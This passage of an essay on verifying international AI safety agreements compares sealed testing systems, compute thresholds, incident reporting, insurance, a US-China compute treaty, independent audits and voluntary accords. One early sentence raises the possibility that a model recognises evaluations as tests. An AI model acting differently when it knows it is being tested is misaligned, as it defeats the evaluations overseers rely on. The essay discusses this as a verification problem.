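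A sealed system would protect secrets well, but it could run only tests that a computer can carry out alone. It couldn't interview an engineer or watch skilled attackers change their approach after each failure. The other parties also wouldn't know whether the developer had submitted its best model, whether the tests measured the real danger, or whether the model recognised them as tests. Harack and colleagues point out that proving you lack an ability takes a great deal of evidence, whereas you can easily prove you have one by demonstrating it.

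Compute can also trigger process duties, as it already does in California and the EU. Scholefield and colleagues found that researchers value thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. In an agreement between rivals, anyone who detected a large training run would know that its owner owed the others a test report, and a missing report would be an obvious breach. A compute trigger removes the argument over which models count, but it doesn't show whether the report is any good. Capable models may also fall below the threshold. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier when it appeared in early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold.

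Incident reporting exposes fewer secrets, because a developer can describe what went wrong without explaining how it trained the model. Reports are also more credible when victims can contradict them. If victims disclosed a quarter of the incidents that affect them, a developer that concealed five such incidents would have a 76% chance of at least one coming out. That is a fairly strong reason to report honestly, but it doesn't apply to incidents inside the developer's own systems, which have no outside victim. Reports would also omit any dangerous ability that weak tests failed to find.

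Liability and insurance could replace some of the inspection between rivals. If developers had to pay for the harm their models cause, they would want insurance, and insurers could demand to see their safety work before setting a price. The insurer would keep what it learned confidential, and rivals would see only whether the developer had cover. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments quickly decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and require frontier developers who sell to the state to have explicit cover for AI risks.

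Relying on insurance would work best for harms common enough for insurers to price. Suppose a developer's poor safeguards create a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the developer and its insurer together could pay $50 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but they would expect to pay only $50 million, so they would have too little reason to spend money on prevention. Insurers also have no past disasters to base a price on. An affordable premium would mean that the insurer expected to pay few claims, not that the model was safe.

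The designs can make up for one another's gaps. A compute trigger can establish that a developer must run a test, a sealed system can confirm that the test was run on the right model, and a neutral inspector can report whether the developer acted on the score. With all three, rivals could rely on a promise to carry out specific steps and wouldn't need to send their own inspectors. They still couldn't tell whether the testers had missed something that a more determined team would have found.

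### What to agree on

Researchers disagree about whether that is enough, and some would build an agreement on something else entirely.

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building an AI much more capable than humans until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and nearly five years to reach 10²⁴. Ten such groups that secretly linked their chips would reach 10²⁴ in about six months.

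Scher and colleagues don't claim that their proposal would be unintrusive. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden ones. The proposal rejects voluntary declarations of chips because, they say, America and China would each assume the other was hiding some. In return, the parties would rely on limits that are far easier to define than "adequate testing".

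Even this treaty would have to restrict research, because better algorithms would defeat a fixed compute limit. The proposal bans work that would make general-purpose AI more capable, and the parties would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The parties would also inspect permitted medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest forbidden research. This would catch only researchers who use their discoveries on monitored chips. The Soviet weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it took a defector to reveal its scale. A compute treaty that lasts for decades would therefore depend on the same kind of evidence that makes process standards hard to verify.

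Unlike process standards, the proposal would stop useful progress along with dangerous progress. It accepts this loss, and says that there isn't yet the political will to adopt such a measure. Anyone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is much lower than the proposal assumes will find the loss too great.

Brundage and colleagues propose that development continue while independent auditors examine how companies manage the risks. They argue that publishing more information can't be enough, because many important details should stay confidential and need expert interpretation. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture periodically, review major events such as new releases as they happen, and monitor fast-changing software automatically. The plan fits the commitments that matter most for misuse, and it suits companies within one country, where an auditor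 can hold secrets on everyone's behalf. However, it requires deep access, and the assurance level that could rule out serious deception isn't feasible yet. American and Chinese companies would also need an auditor that both governments trusted.

The best case for voluntary accords is that they can begin now and go further than the law. Anthropic offered METR, an outside group, access like an employee's, which California's law doesn't require. A voluntary process can also teach the participants something even if it never identifies a cheat. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the April meeting that the Convention on Nuclear Safety and its peer review were indispensable, especially for countries starting nuclear power programmes. Scher and colleagues, who want the strictest agreement of all, would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures. But voluntary accords are most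 likely to hold when developers give up little by keeping them. A developer that is about to lose its lead can withdraw, and the other signatories may not find out why.

Sceptics doubt that any of these agreements would restrain a determined rival. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that Washington tends to protect arms-control agreements by avoiding serious action against violations, and keeps to the terms long after its opponents have stopped. It also doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider vital to their goals. The INF Treaty offers some support. Its inspections ended in 2001, and the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but didn't withdraw until 2019, a delay longer than the time since GPT-4's release.

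Evidence is useless if nobody acts on it, as the sceptics say, and better verification can't fix that. Even so, the treaties on battleships and missiles limited those weapons for years, and rivals who expect each other to cheat still benefit from learning about it early. The signatories to an AI agreement could also decide on a response before anyone breaks a rule. For example, a missing test report could automatically release the other parties from their own commitment to delay. The developer would then lose the advantage of a secret head start as soon as its rivals noticed the missing report, and nobody would have to prove that it had acted in bad faith.
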